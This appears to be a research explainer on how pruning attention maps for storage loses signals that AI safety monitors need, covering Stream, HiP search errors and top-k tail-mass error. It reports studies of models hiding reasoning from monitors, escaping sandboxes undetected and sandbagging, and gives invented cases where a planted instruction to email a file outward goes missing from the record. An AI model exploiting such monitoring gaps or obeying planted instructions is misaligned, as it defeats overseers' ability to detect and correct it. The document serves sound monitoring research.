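# What is lost when attention patterns are pruned for safety monitoring

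## Attention maps and the monitors that read them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. At each token, the model draws on earlier tokens in unequal amounts, and an attention map is the table of those amounts. Researchers read these maps to find out which earlier words contributed to an answer. In principle, a map could also show a supervisor that an AI agent took an instruction from a web page when it should have taken it from its user.

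The attention maps of a long text are too large to store or read in full, so researchers prune them by deleting most of the entries, often more than 90%. They can check whether the model still produces the same next words using only the remaining entries. Even if it does, those entries may still lack what a safety monitor needs, such as evidence that the model is deceiving its user or following an instruction planted in a document.

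### How attention works

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the text. An attention head multiplies each vector by three matrices learned in training, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. The head uses queries and keys only for matching, and the value holds the content that moves if the match is good.

To update one position, the head does the following:

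1. It takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own (multiply the numbers pairwise and add up the products). Each result is a score.
2. It turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the sum of all these powers. The weights are positive and sum to 1.
3. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

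For a whole text at once, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, write the same steps in matrix form, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into Q, K and V:

S = QKᵀ,  P = softmax(S),  O = PV

P is the attention map. Its entry for position i reading from position j is exp(s_ij) divided by the sum of exp(s_im) over all positions m that i may read from. Most models divide the scores s_ij by the square root of the number of entries in the key vector before the softmax, which keeps long vectors from producing extreme weights.

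The model multiplies the head's output by one more matrix and adds the result to the vector already at that position. It also adds the outputs of the layer's other heads, each multiplied by a matrix in the same way, and the output of a separate block that works on each position alone. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the heads of the next layer compute their queries, keys and values from it. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 8 heads each, so a single text produces 272 attention maps.

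A single layer's attention map may not show where information originated, because the information can pass through other positions in earlier layers. For example, position 50 can copy something from position 10 in an early layer, and position 90 can then copy it from position 50 in a later one. The later map links position 90 to position 50 but may not link it to position 10, where the information came from.

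### Three tokens, worked through

This example uses the text "Do not delete", with one token per word, and a head whose vectors have only two numbers each. It uses invented values and omits the square-root scaling. The query at the third position is (1, 1).

| Position read from | Key | Score | e to the score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do | (1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) |
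| not | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| delete | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |

The powers add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The output is 0.67 × (0.1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (1, 0), or about (0.31, 0.90).

"Do" receives two thirds of the attention but contributes only 0.07 to the result. It is a toy version of an attention sink, a position (often the first token) that receives much attention while contributing little content. "Not" receives 9 percent of the attention but supplies all of the second number, because its value vector is long. If later layers use that second number to tell a prohibition from a command, the distinction depends entirely on the smallest attention weight in the row.

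The other two rows of the map are short. "Do" can read only from itself, with weight 1. "Not", with a query of (1, 0), gets a score of 1 for both positions open to it, so it reads half from "Do" and half from itself. Drawn as a directed graph, with positions as nodes and arrows running the way the content flows, the map looks like this:

```
        0.50             0.09
  Do ----------> not ----------> delete
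   |                                ^
   +--------------------------------+
                  0.67

  self-loops:  Do 1.00   not 0.50   delete 0.24
```

The weights arriving at a node, including its self-loop, always sum to 1. The weights leaving a node have no fixed sum, and for "Do" they add up to 2.17. An attention sink appears in this graph as a node with heavy outgoing edges throughout the text. Three tokens give six edges, and T tokens give T(T + 1)/2. Pruning a map means deleting some of these edges.

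### Why researchers cut the maps

At 100,000 tokens, one head's full attention map has ten billion cells. Rosser and colleagues put its size at 20 GB in 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. They report 3.84 TB for all the maps of Gemma 3 4B, but their own figures give 5.44 TB (34 layers × 8 heads × 20 GB).

A more efficient storage format would need less space. Almost half of each table is empty because no position attends to a later one, and some models, including Gemma 3, limit some layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. These savings only delay the problem, because the full table grows with the square of the text's length. At a million tokens, which the same paper calls a standard context length for frontier models, one full map takes 2 TB and 272 of them take 544 TB.

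Activations, the model's internal vectors, need far less storage than attention maps. With 2,500 numbers per token, a plausible width for a model of this size, the residual stream of all 34 layers at 100,000 tokens takes up about 17 GB, less than a single head's attention map.

The model can also run without storing the full map. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, processes the map in blocks and produces exactly the same output without holding the whole map in memory. A monitor therefore can't just collect the maps during normal operation, and computing all or part of them separately takes extra computation. This is probably one reason so much of the research uses short texts. Rosser and colleagues note that many recent interpretability studies leave anything beyond 100 tokens to future work. Their Stream algorithm searches for the strongest blocks of links and drops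 the others, removing 90 to 99 percent of the links in their case studies.

### What monitors read today

A monitor is a system that reads a model's text or internal state to flag unsafe behaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

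Most monitoring in use relies on text. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent typically reviews another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this reasoning was a promising place to look for an intent to misbehave, but that the opportunity might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* provided encouraging early evidence. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, and frontier models were generally monitorable, though imperfectly.

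In AISI's technical report of December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave topics out in ordinary use.

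Another experiment in the same account showed the monitor only the model's actions, not its reasoning. Models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In the most weakly defended sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

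Developers report the same trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

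If models write out less of their reasoning, the obvious alternative is to inspect their internals. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect, say, deception. Probes are already in use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring system, which start with activation probes at the bottom, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. At Anthropic, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives the decline of written reasoning as a reason to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. However, probes can become less reliable as models and tasks change. The LessWrong post *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough* recalls AISI's research on sandbagging, in which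 a model deliberately underperforms on a test of a capability it has. Deception probes did well at first in that research, then degraded on larger models and harder tasks.

Attention maps are used mostly in research. They are not among the layers that OpenAI lists, and in AISI's description of typical practice, monitors read actions and reasoning text. When safety researchers do use attention, it is usually to investigate one behaviour in one model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), for example, researchers used attention scores to work out why Claude 3.5 Haiku picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions after a user announces a harmful purpose.

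Part of the hesitation comes from an old argument over whether attention is enough to explain what goes on inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this argument began as soon as the arrival of transformers set off a wave of attention visualisation around 2019. The three-token example gives one reason for doubt, since two thirds of the weight went to a word that contributed almost nothing.

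An attention map can show which words a state came from. A probe can detect that the state at some position resembles deception or obedience to a command, but it does not by itself identify those words. When an agent reads emails and web pages, the source of a state can be what a supervisor most needs to know, so losing links matters even though few monitors currently use them.

### Where the pruning happens

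Researchers use "pruning" for interventions at three different places, and a finding about one does not apply to the others.

Pruning the saved copy of a model's attention maps doesn't change the deployed model, which still runs with all its links. If a deleted link contributed to a behaviour, the behaviour still happened, but the saved maps no longer contain the evidence of that link.

Pruning the trained model means retraining it until it uses fewer links. The record can then be both small and complete. But the retrained network may do the same task in a different way, so what a reader learns from its maps applies to the original model only to the extent that the two work alike.

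A serving system can prune a running model's memory, usually to reduce costs. As a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of earlier positions in the KV cache. If the serving system drops or skips some of these entries, the model itself loses access to them. If the dropped entries held the system's safety instructions, the model's behaviour may get worse while the monitor's record remains accurate.

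### What would count as a loss

Almost any pruning loses information, but the loss matters for safety monitoring when it includes a safety-relevant signal, meaning information that changes a monitor's verdict on a harmful case. Evaluators can test for this by running the monitor on both the full and pruned records of cases known to be harmful, then counting the cases where the verdict changes from harmful to harmless.

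Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when more than 5 percent of an agent's attention, at the moment it acts, goes to text from an outside web page. Forty attention links to that text, each with a weight of 0.002, total 8 percent and trigger the alarm. A pruning rule that drops all forty as too weak prevents the alarm, even though the model's next word may well be the same with or without them. Pruning would not affect a monitor that detects the planted instruction directly in the page's text, because that monitor doesn't use the links.

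Weak links are easily confused with rare ones. A link is weak if its attention weight is small in the text at hand, and rare if it appears in few texts. A rare link may be very strong when it does appear. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a secret trigger phrase that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000. A top-k rule, which keeps the k strongest links of each position, will keep that link whenever it appears. A researcher who ranks whole heads by their average contribution over 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the trigger even once, and may well discard the head as idle. By contrast, a head might form the link from "not" to "delete" in every text that contains a prohibition, but at a weight of 0.09, top-k would still remove that link first.

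The remedy for missing rare links is to use more texts, or texts written to provoke the behaviour. If weak links are being lost, the pruning should keep more of each row, or the monitor should at least record the tail mass, which is the total attention weight on the dropped links. That total can be large in long texts. With 100,000 positions to attend to, an even split would give each a weight of 0.00001, and 5,000 links at ten times that weight would together hold half of a position's attention.

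## Cutting a recorded attention map down to a few links

Stream, which Rosser and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, prunes attention maps without computing them in full. For each stretch of text, it searches for the few earlier stretches with the strongest links and stores their locations.

Stream's search comes from *HiP Attention* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), which introduced hierarchically pruned (HiP) attention to speed up models on long texts. HiP drops links inside the running model, while Stream uses almost the same search to build a record for researchers.

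### How the search works

Stream first cuts the text into blocks. A block of 32 tokens is roughly a sentence, and one of 128 is roughly a paragraph. Each block serves both as a query block, which reads from other blocks, and as a key block, which others read from. For every head and every query block, Stream does the following:

1. It divides the row of key blocks into k ranges of equal length, called branches.
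2. It cuts each branch in half, which gives 2k branches.
3. It scores each branch by the first block in it that the query block may read from. The score is the largest dot product between any query in the query block and any key in that first block. Branches that lie entirely later in the text drop out.
4. It keeps the k branches with the highest scores and discards the rest.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every branch is a single block.

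The k remaining blocks are the record for that query block. Each round scores only 2k blocks, and doubling the length of the text adds one round. For a fixed k and a text of T tokens, the total time therefore grows in proportion to T log T, and the memory in proportion to T.

To choose k, Stream runs a binary search for the smallest value at which the model still produces the first two tokens of its original output. It tests each value by running the model with all the discarded links switched off. These trial runs don't change the links a deployed model uses.

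The first three layers keep all their links. Lee and colleagues found that attention in the earliest layers is spread more widely and that pruning it can badly hurt performance. Rosser and colleagues repeated the check and reached the same conclusion.

The dense layers make a complete record hard to store. For Gemma 3 4B at 100,000 tokens, the full maps of three layers would take up 480 GB (3 layers × 8 heads × 20 GB). A record that leaves out the dense layers won't show any copying between positions that happened there, or where the copied information came from.

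### Thought anchors and receiver heads

Rosser and colleagues tried Stream on two tasks, one of which comes from research on reasoning models, which can write thousands of words before answering. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) investigated which sentences in that reasoning matter. They call a sentence a thought anchor if it has an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows.

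They studied R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. The study measured a sentence's importance in three ways:

- **Resampling.** The model continues from just before the sentence 100 times. The researchers compare the final answers it reaches after writing that sentence with those it reaches after writing something different in meaning.
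- **Attention received.** The researchers measure how much attention later sentences pay to the sentence, using heads that concentrate on a few places.
- **Suppression.** They block all attention to the sentence, in every layer and head, and measure how the model's predictions for later tokens change.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first incorrectly arrived at 20. In sentence 13 of its solution (counting from 0), it proposed converting the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. This sentence mattered more than any other in the resampling test. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, missed the sentence's importance because the model hadn't yet done the proposed calculation.

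The attention method averages each head's map over pairs of sentences. For each sentence, it then calculates the average attention received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads give a few sentences far more attention than the others get. Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads and identify them by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

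Receiver heads are fairly consistent across problems and with one another. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, against 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. The receiver heads concentrated on sentences in which the model made a plan, expressed doubt or checked its work, and gave little attention to routine calculation.

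It's less clear how much the model relies on these heads. The attention a sentence received through them correlated at only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling test. Bogdan and colleagues also switched heads off and measured accuracy on 32 problems, where the intact model scored 64 percent. Removing 512 of the 1,920 heads, chosen for their high kurtosis, cut accuracy to 28 percent. Removing 512 other heads from the same layers cut it to 37 percent, a statistically significant difference. With 256 heads removed, accuracy was 49 and 53 percent respectively, too close to tell apart, and removing 128 heads made no significant difference.

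Bogdan and colleagues warn that attention weights don't measure causation, and that a sentence's position affects its score. The sentences just after an early sentence have few others to attend to, while a late sentence is close to every sentence that attends to it. The method's advantage is that it needs no extra runs of the model. Other researchers have already reused it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) identifies thought anchors by the attention they receive through receiver heads from sentences several steps later.

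### What Stream kept

Rosser and colleagues repeated the attention analysis on a smaller model from the same family, R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B, using 32-token blocks in place of sentences. On reasoning traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, Stream pruned 97 to 99 percent of the links while preserving the next two tokens. The pruned maps still showed the attention peaks that mark possible thought anchors.

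The percentages must describe only the layers that Stream prunes, because in any model with fewer than 100 layers, three dense layers alone contain more than 3 percent of the links.

The paper also reports that the pruned records take 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than full maps. Pruning 99 percent of the links would reduce memory only by a factor of 100. Much of the remaining saving comes from storing one location for each pair of blocks instead of 32 × 32 = 1,024 individual links. Such a record can show that one sentence-length stretch drew on another, but not which word drew on which. That may be enough to trace an action to a suspicious paragraph, but not to tell whether the model attended to the "not" in "do not delete".

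The blocks that set out the problem and those that gave the final answer received the most attention. Rosser and colleagues attributed this to attention sinks at the start of the text and to tokens near the end attending to their neighbours. Sentences expressing planning, doubt and self-checking stood out in longer traces, as they had for Bogdan and colleagues, but calculation dominated in shorter ones. Different heads qualified as receiver heads at different context lengths, and receiver heads became harder to identify as the text grew. A monitor that tracked a fixed list of receiver heads chosen on short texts could therefore be tracking the wrong ones in a long agent session.

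The other task was needle retrieval, in which the model has to find one planted fact (the needle) in a long stretch of filler. Rosser and colleagues tested Gemma 3 1B on texts of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. Stream discarded 90 to 96 percent of the links, and the model could still produce two consecutive tokens of the needle.

They also tried to trace the needle's route through the model. In a 1,000-token text, retrieval worked with k = 6 and failed with k = 3, so they removed the k = 3 links from the k = 6 set. The remaining links showed two routes from the needle to the output, one through two blocks just past the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks. This method is useful for narrowing down the possible routes, but it doesn't prove that the model needed both, because the larger k also lets in links that have nothing to do with the answer.

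Above 8,000 tokens, the model began to miss needles placed towards the end of the text. Rosser and colleagues blame the fixed k. A text of 20,000 tokens has 625 blocks of 32 tokens. With k = 12, the twelfth block keeps everything it may read from, while the last block keeps 12 of 625, or about 2 percent. They suggest varying k along the text. *vAttention* (2025) describes a related problem, that one fixed level of sparsity doesn't suit every attention module in a model. Some newer methods therefore keep as many links as it takes to reach a set share of the total attention weight.

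The fixed k explains why long texts are harder, but it doesn't fully explain why late needles are, because the model writes its answer at the end of the text, where pruning is harshest, wherever the needle is. Late needles may be harder because fewer lightly pruned blocks can attend to them and pass their information on. How much pruning causes these failures is also unclear, because the paper's formula for its sparsity setting contradicts its description of that setting.

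Losing links near the end of the text is a problem for monitoring an agent, because its most recent actions are there, and the web page or email that prompted them may be there too.

### Links that matter only later

Stream can lose an important link in two ways. The two-token test may accept a record that lacks the link (a criterion error), or the search may miss a link that belongs among the strongest k (a search error).

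Here is an invented case of a criterion error. A user asks an agent to summarise a document, and the prompt fills eight blocks. Block 1 is an attention sink, and blocks 7 and 8 hold the main findings and the user's request. Block 3 contains a planted instruction to email the file to an outside address once the summary is done. For the query block where the output begins, block 3 has only the fourth-strongest link. Stream tries k = 4, then 2, then 3:

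| k | Blocks kept | First two tokens | Rest of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no pruning) | all | "The report" | Summary, then the email |
| 4 | 1, 3, 7, 8 | "The report" | Summary, then the email |
| 3 | 1, 7, 8 | "The report" | Summary only |
| 2 | 1, 7 | "Please tell" | A question about what the user wants |

Stream selects k = 3, the smallest value that passes. The real model read block 3 and sent the email, but the record has no link to block 3. A supervisor who checks the record to learn why the agent sent the email will not find the instruction.

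A supervisor could catch this case by running the test again when the agent begins to write the email. The next two tokens would then depend on the instruction, and k = 3 would fail. But the supervisor would have to know when to test. A test run only at the end of a long session checks just the two tokens that follow, so pruning can remove any link behind the agent's earlier actions that doesn't affect those two tokens.

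The base-16 problem shows that the delay can be long. The sentence that led the model to correct its answer had no effect on what the model would have said if it had answered straight away. In the suppression test, Bogdan and colleagues also found a link from sentence 12, where the model decided to check its first answer, to sentence 66, where it explained the mistake.

The parts of the text a model needs also change as it writes. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) measured this on sequences of 256,000 tokens and found that each token may draw on a small part of the text, while later tokens together draw on much of it. Stream can partly follow these shifts because it searches again for every query block. But it uses the same k for every block, and that k was just large enough for two tokens.

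The test is also stricter for some texts than others. In needle retrieval, the two tokens come from the planted fact, and the model can't easily guess them. In a reasoning trace, the next two tokens might be the rest of a stock phrase or an equation, which the model could complete from the last few words. This may partly explain why Stream could prune more from reasoning traces than from needle texts, although the two experiments also used different models.

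Rosser and colleagues address the worry about later output by comparing different values of k. They found that once k was large enough to produce two matching tokens, the model typically reproduced its entire original output at any higher k. They didn't use perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, because they say nobody knows how large a rise should count as damage.

The reply gives some reason to expect fewer criterion errors in ordinary text. It is weaker for safety monitoring, where the cases that matter are unusual, such as an instruction that takes effect only after the normal work is finished. A result that holds "typically" on mathematics and needle retrieval may still fail in those cases. To find out, researchers would need to run the same comparison on texts with delayed instructions.

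Even a perfect match over the whole output is only weak evidence that the parts missing from the record did nothing. If a planted instruction appears twice, the model can use either copy, so dropping the link to one changes nothing. In their experiment with receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues removed the 128 heads with the highest kurtosis without a significant loss of accuracy. They suggest that long reasoning gives the model many chances to correct errors and compensate.

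Rosser and colleagues accept much of this. They make no causal claims for Stream, which covers only attention, and they say that matching two tokens is a practical stand-in that may miss part of the causal path. They leave a theoretical guarantee about which pathways survive a given level of pruning to future work. They also say the real validation would be a new discovery made with Stream.

### Strong links that the search misses

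A search error can remove even the strongest link in a row. In this second invented example, a query block can read from eight key blocks, and k is 2. The exact scores are:

| Key block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

Blocks 6 and 8 have the highest scores, so a correct top-2 rule would keep them. Stream starts with two branches, blocks 1–4 and 5–8, and halves them:

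```
Round 1    [1 2]     [3 4]     [5 6]     [7 8]
scored      1: 5      3: 3      5: 1      7: 4
            keep      drop      drop      keep

Round 2    [1]       [2]       [7]       [8]
scored      5         2         4         6
            keep      drop      drop      keep
```

The record contains blocks 1 and 8. Stream discarded block 6 in the first round without scoring it, because the block just before it had a low score. If each block were a single token, block 6 would hold 93 percent of the attention weight. An exact top-k rule would have kept block 6 even with k = 1, so this omission is unrelated to whether weak links matter.

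The search is certain to find the strongest blocks only if the first round scores every block, which requires k to be at least half the number of blocks. Heavy pruning uses a much smaller k. With 625 blocks and k = 12, the first round scores at most 24 blocks, so each scored block represents about 26 blocks.

The search works as well as it does because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar attention scores, which Lee and colleagues call attention locality. Their later paper, *A Training-Free Sub-Quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework with Hierarchically Pruned Attention* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), uses this to prove a theorem for the simplest case, in which the search looks for one strongest key and chooses between two branches. The theorem assumes that the difference between two keys' scores follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread that grows with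 the distance between the keys. Under these assumptions, the branch whose centre key scores higher is more likely to contain the strongest key.

This statement is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the search will find any particular link. It also doesn't cover Stream, which scores the first block of a branch rather than the centre one. HiP's 2024 version also scored the first block, but the 2025 version switched to the centre one.

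The choice between the first-block rule and the centre rule matters most near the boundary between two branches. Suppose one branch holds blocks 1–8, another holds blocks 9–16, and block 7 is the strongest. Under the first-block rule, the search compares blocks 1 and 9. Block 9 is closer to block 7, so locality favours the wrong branch. Under the centre rule, the search compares blocks 4 and 12. Block 4 is closer, so locality favours the branch that contains block 7.

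The centre rule has problems too. Lee and colleagues report that in the last few rounds, when the remaining branches are short and close together, the search does little better than choosing at random. Keeping all the tokens around the selected blocks raised performance on a set of long-text tasks from 92 to 98 percent of the full model's, but they left this step out because it more than doubled prompt processing time. Stream may be less affected by the near-random choices when it uses large blocks, because it never has to choose between single tokens.

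Planted instructions may be especially easy to miss. A single sentence addressed to the agent, in the middle of a page about something else, can score very differently from the text around it, and locality fails when that happens. A needle in filler text is similar, and Stream did keep the links needed to retrieve needles. But in that experiment, if the search missed the needle, the model gave the wrong tokens, so the two-token test failed and Stream had to try a larger k. The test doesn't catch a missed instruction that takes effect forty tokens later, so a search error and a criterion error can combine to hide it.

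To improve the search, Lee and colleagues ran it several times with small random changes to the choice of branches and combined the results. This recovered important links that a single search had missed, and in their tests on Llama 2 7B, it could replace the three dense layers with little or no loss in prediction quality. *Extending Language Model Context Up to 3 Million Tokens* (2025) describes a successor to HiP that estimates which token in each chunk is strongest before deciding which chunks to drop, and reports that it is more accurate than HiP.

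In *Recursive Sparse Attention*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also search a tree, but they keep a summary of each unselected branch, made up of one key and the average of the branch's value vectors. The model reads these summaries along with the selected tokens. With one million tokens of context, it attends to a number of entries equal to 1.16 percent of the context length. It scores 60.5 on RULER, a set of long-text tests, against 40.0 for the best alternative they tried. They designed the method to run models faster and had to train the model to use it. A monitoring record could similarly store a rough total for each discarded branch, but this total would reveal block 6 only if the method for estimating it picked up the one high score among low ones.

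Researchers can also measure search errors directly by computing every attention score for a sample of positions and comparing the true top k with the blocks that Stream kept. At 100,000 tokens, checking 100 positions in a head takes at most ten million dot products, or 0.1 percent of the full table. The best positions to sample are those where an agent takes an action, since a supervisor is most likely to need those rows.

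## The error left by dropping weak links

Even a search that always found the strongest k links would leave out the weak ones. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact formula for the resulting error in one head at one position.

### The head–tail identity

Write p for a link's attention weight, v for its value vector and τ for the tail mass. The kept links then hold a total weight of 1 − τ. Each group of links has an average value, weighted by attention:

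μ_kept = (sum of p·v over the kept links) / (1 − τ)

μ_dropped = (sum of p·v over the dropped links) / τ

The head's full output mixes the two averages in proportion to their weight:

full output = (1 − τ) μ_kept + τ μ_dropped

Pruning methods usually rescale the kept weights so that they sum to 1 again, which makes the pruned output equal to μ_kept. Subtracting it from the full output gives the identity:

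full output − pruned output = τ (μ_dropped − μ_kept)

The size of the error is therefore the tail mass times the distance between the average dropped value and the average kept value. The derivation does not assume that the kept links are the strongest, so the formula also covers strong links that a search has missed. If the kept weights are not rescaled, the error is τ μ_dropped.

The tail mass τ is also the total variation distance between the weights before and after pruning, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. The dropped links lose τ in total and rescaling adds τ to the kept links, so the distance is (τ + τ)/2 = τ. This distance does not depend on what the links carry.

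In the "Do not delete" example, top-k with k = 2 drops "not". The other two links average (0.34, 0), while the full output is (0.31, 0.90). Pruning removes only 9 percent of the weight, but the error is almost as long as the full output.

Tzachristas and colleagues also bound the error when the two averages are unknown. The error is at most τ times the largest distance between a kept value vector and a dropped one. If no value vector is longer than C, the error is at most 2Cτ. A small tail mass therefore guarantees only that the error is small relative to the length of the value vectors.

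All of this applies to one head with fixed scores. When a running model drops links, its later layers receive different inputs and compute different scores, and the errors can grow or cancel from layer to layer.

### A missed alarm at 2 percent

Many monitors need only one number from a vector, its component along a chosen direction. A probe might have learned, for instance, that states far along one direction go with obedience to planted instructions. In this invented example, a monitor raises an alarm when a head's output along such a direction exceeds 0.15:

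| Links | Total attention weight | Average value along the direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |

The full output is 0.2, which triggers the alarm. The pruned output is 0, so the monitor misses the case even though pruning removed only 2 percent of the weight. If the dropped links are all alike, restoring half of them would raise the output only to 0.10, and restoring about three quarters would trigger the alarm again.

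A probe that reads the deployed model's activations would still measure 0.2. The miss occurs when a monitor recalculates the output from the pruned record, perhaps to identify which part of the text produced the reading.

The error is small if the dropped links carry much the same content as the kept ones. In the example, the dropped links carry entirely different content, and you can't tell this from their low attention weights.

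### Why weight is a poor guide to influence

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a link by the length of the vector it adds to the output. This is the attention weight times the length of the value vector after it is multiplied by the head's output matrix. They tested this measure on BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In the head where the lengths of these transformed vectors varied most, the longest was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

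Separator tokens, commas and full stops received large weights in BERT but contributed little. For separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely offset each other. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06), so a low weight didn't indicate whether the vector was long or short.

They found that common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, which counts against the "Do not delete" example because "not" is a common word. The correlation averages over all heads, though, so it doesn't rule out a head that handles negation differently.

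Direction matters as well as length, since two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

contribution = attention weight × (length of value / length of output) × cosine of the angle between them

The cosine is 1 when the value and output point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The contributions in a row sum to 1, and some can be negative. In the "Do not delete" example, "not" has 9 percent of the attention weight but 89 percent of the contribution, while "Do" has 67 percent of the weight and 2 percent of the contribution.

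In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variation in tokens' contributions when the first token was excluded and 5.5 percent when it was included. Weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83 percent with the first token excluded. Cunningham and Cirone also took four models and set the values of the tokens ranked least important to zero, leaving attention sinks unchanged. Ranking tokens by contribution harmed predictions least, and ranking them by attention weight harmed predictions most.

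A pruning rule could therefore keep the links with the largest contributions. That would help a monitor whose direction makes up much of the head's output, but a monitor can also need a direction that makes up only a small part of it. For that monitor, it would be better to rank links by their weight times their value along the monitored direction, which requires the researcher to know the direction before pruning. If someone finds a useful direction later, pruning may already have removed the links that contribute most to it.

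#### Attention sinks

Attention sinks can make the tail mass look less important than it is. Across five open-weight models, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector at the sink was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink's value as zero. The head's output is then the weighted average over all other links, multiplied by their total weight, so it shrinks as the sink takes more weight. When the sink has nearly all the weight, the head's output is close to zero, which *One Token Is Enough* (2026) calls an approximate "no-op".

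Suppose an attention sink takes 90 percent of the attention weight, the kept content links take 8 percent, and the dropped links take 2 percent. The tail mass is 2 percent, but the dropped links hold a fifth of the weight that carries content.

If a researcher deletes the sink from the record as uninformative and rescales the remaining weights, the error gets worse. Each remaining weight becomes ten times as large, so a head that was almost switched off appears fully active.

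Sinks also seem to affect the model's output directly. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They found that this vector pointed slightly against the other tokens' value vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors had an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Their explanation is that many small weights would otherwise push the output along a shared direction, and the sink partly cancels this push.

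#### Weak links that add up

The shared direction matters for pruning because it stops the weak links from averaging out. If n value vectors all have length 1 and an average cosine of ρ with one another, the length of their plain average is

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

For 5,000 unrelated vectors (ρ = 0), the average has a length of 0.014, so the tail hardly matters. With ρ = 0.2, the length is 0.45, almost half that of a single vector. Rescaling the kept links can restore some of this shared part, but not much when a sink holds most of the kept weight. The size of the effect will vary, since *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* found ordinary value vectors ranging from roughly perpendicular to positively aligned.

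### How much weight the tail holds

The tail mass depends on the pruning rule, the length of the text and the model. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (Fan and Tan, 2026) compares several rules on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Kascade* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and *OpenAttention* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) report measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on longer texts. *OpenAttention* also gives figures for HashAttention, a practical search method that estimates which links are strongest from compact codes.

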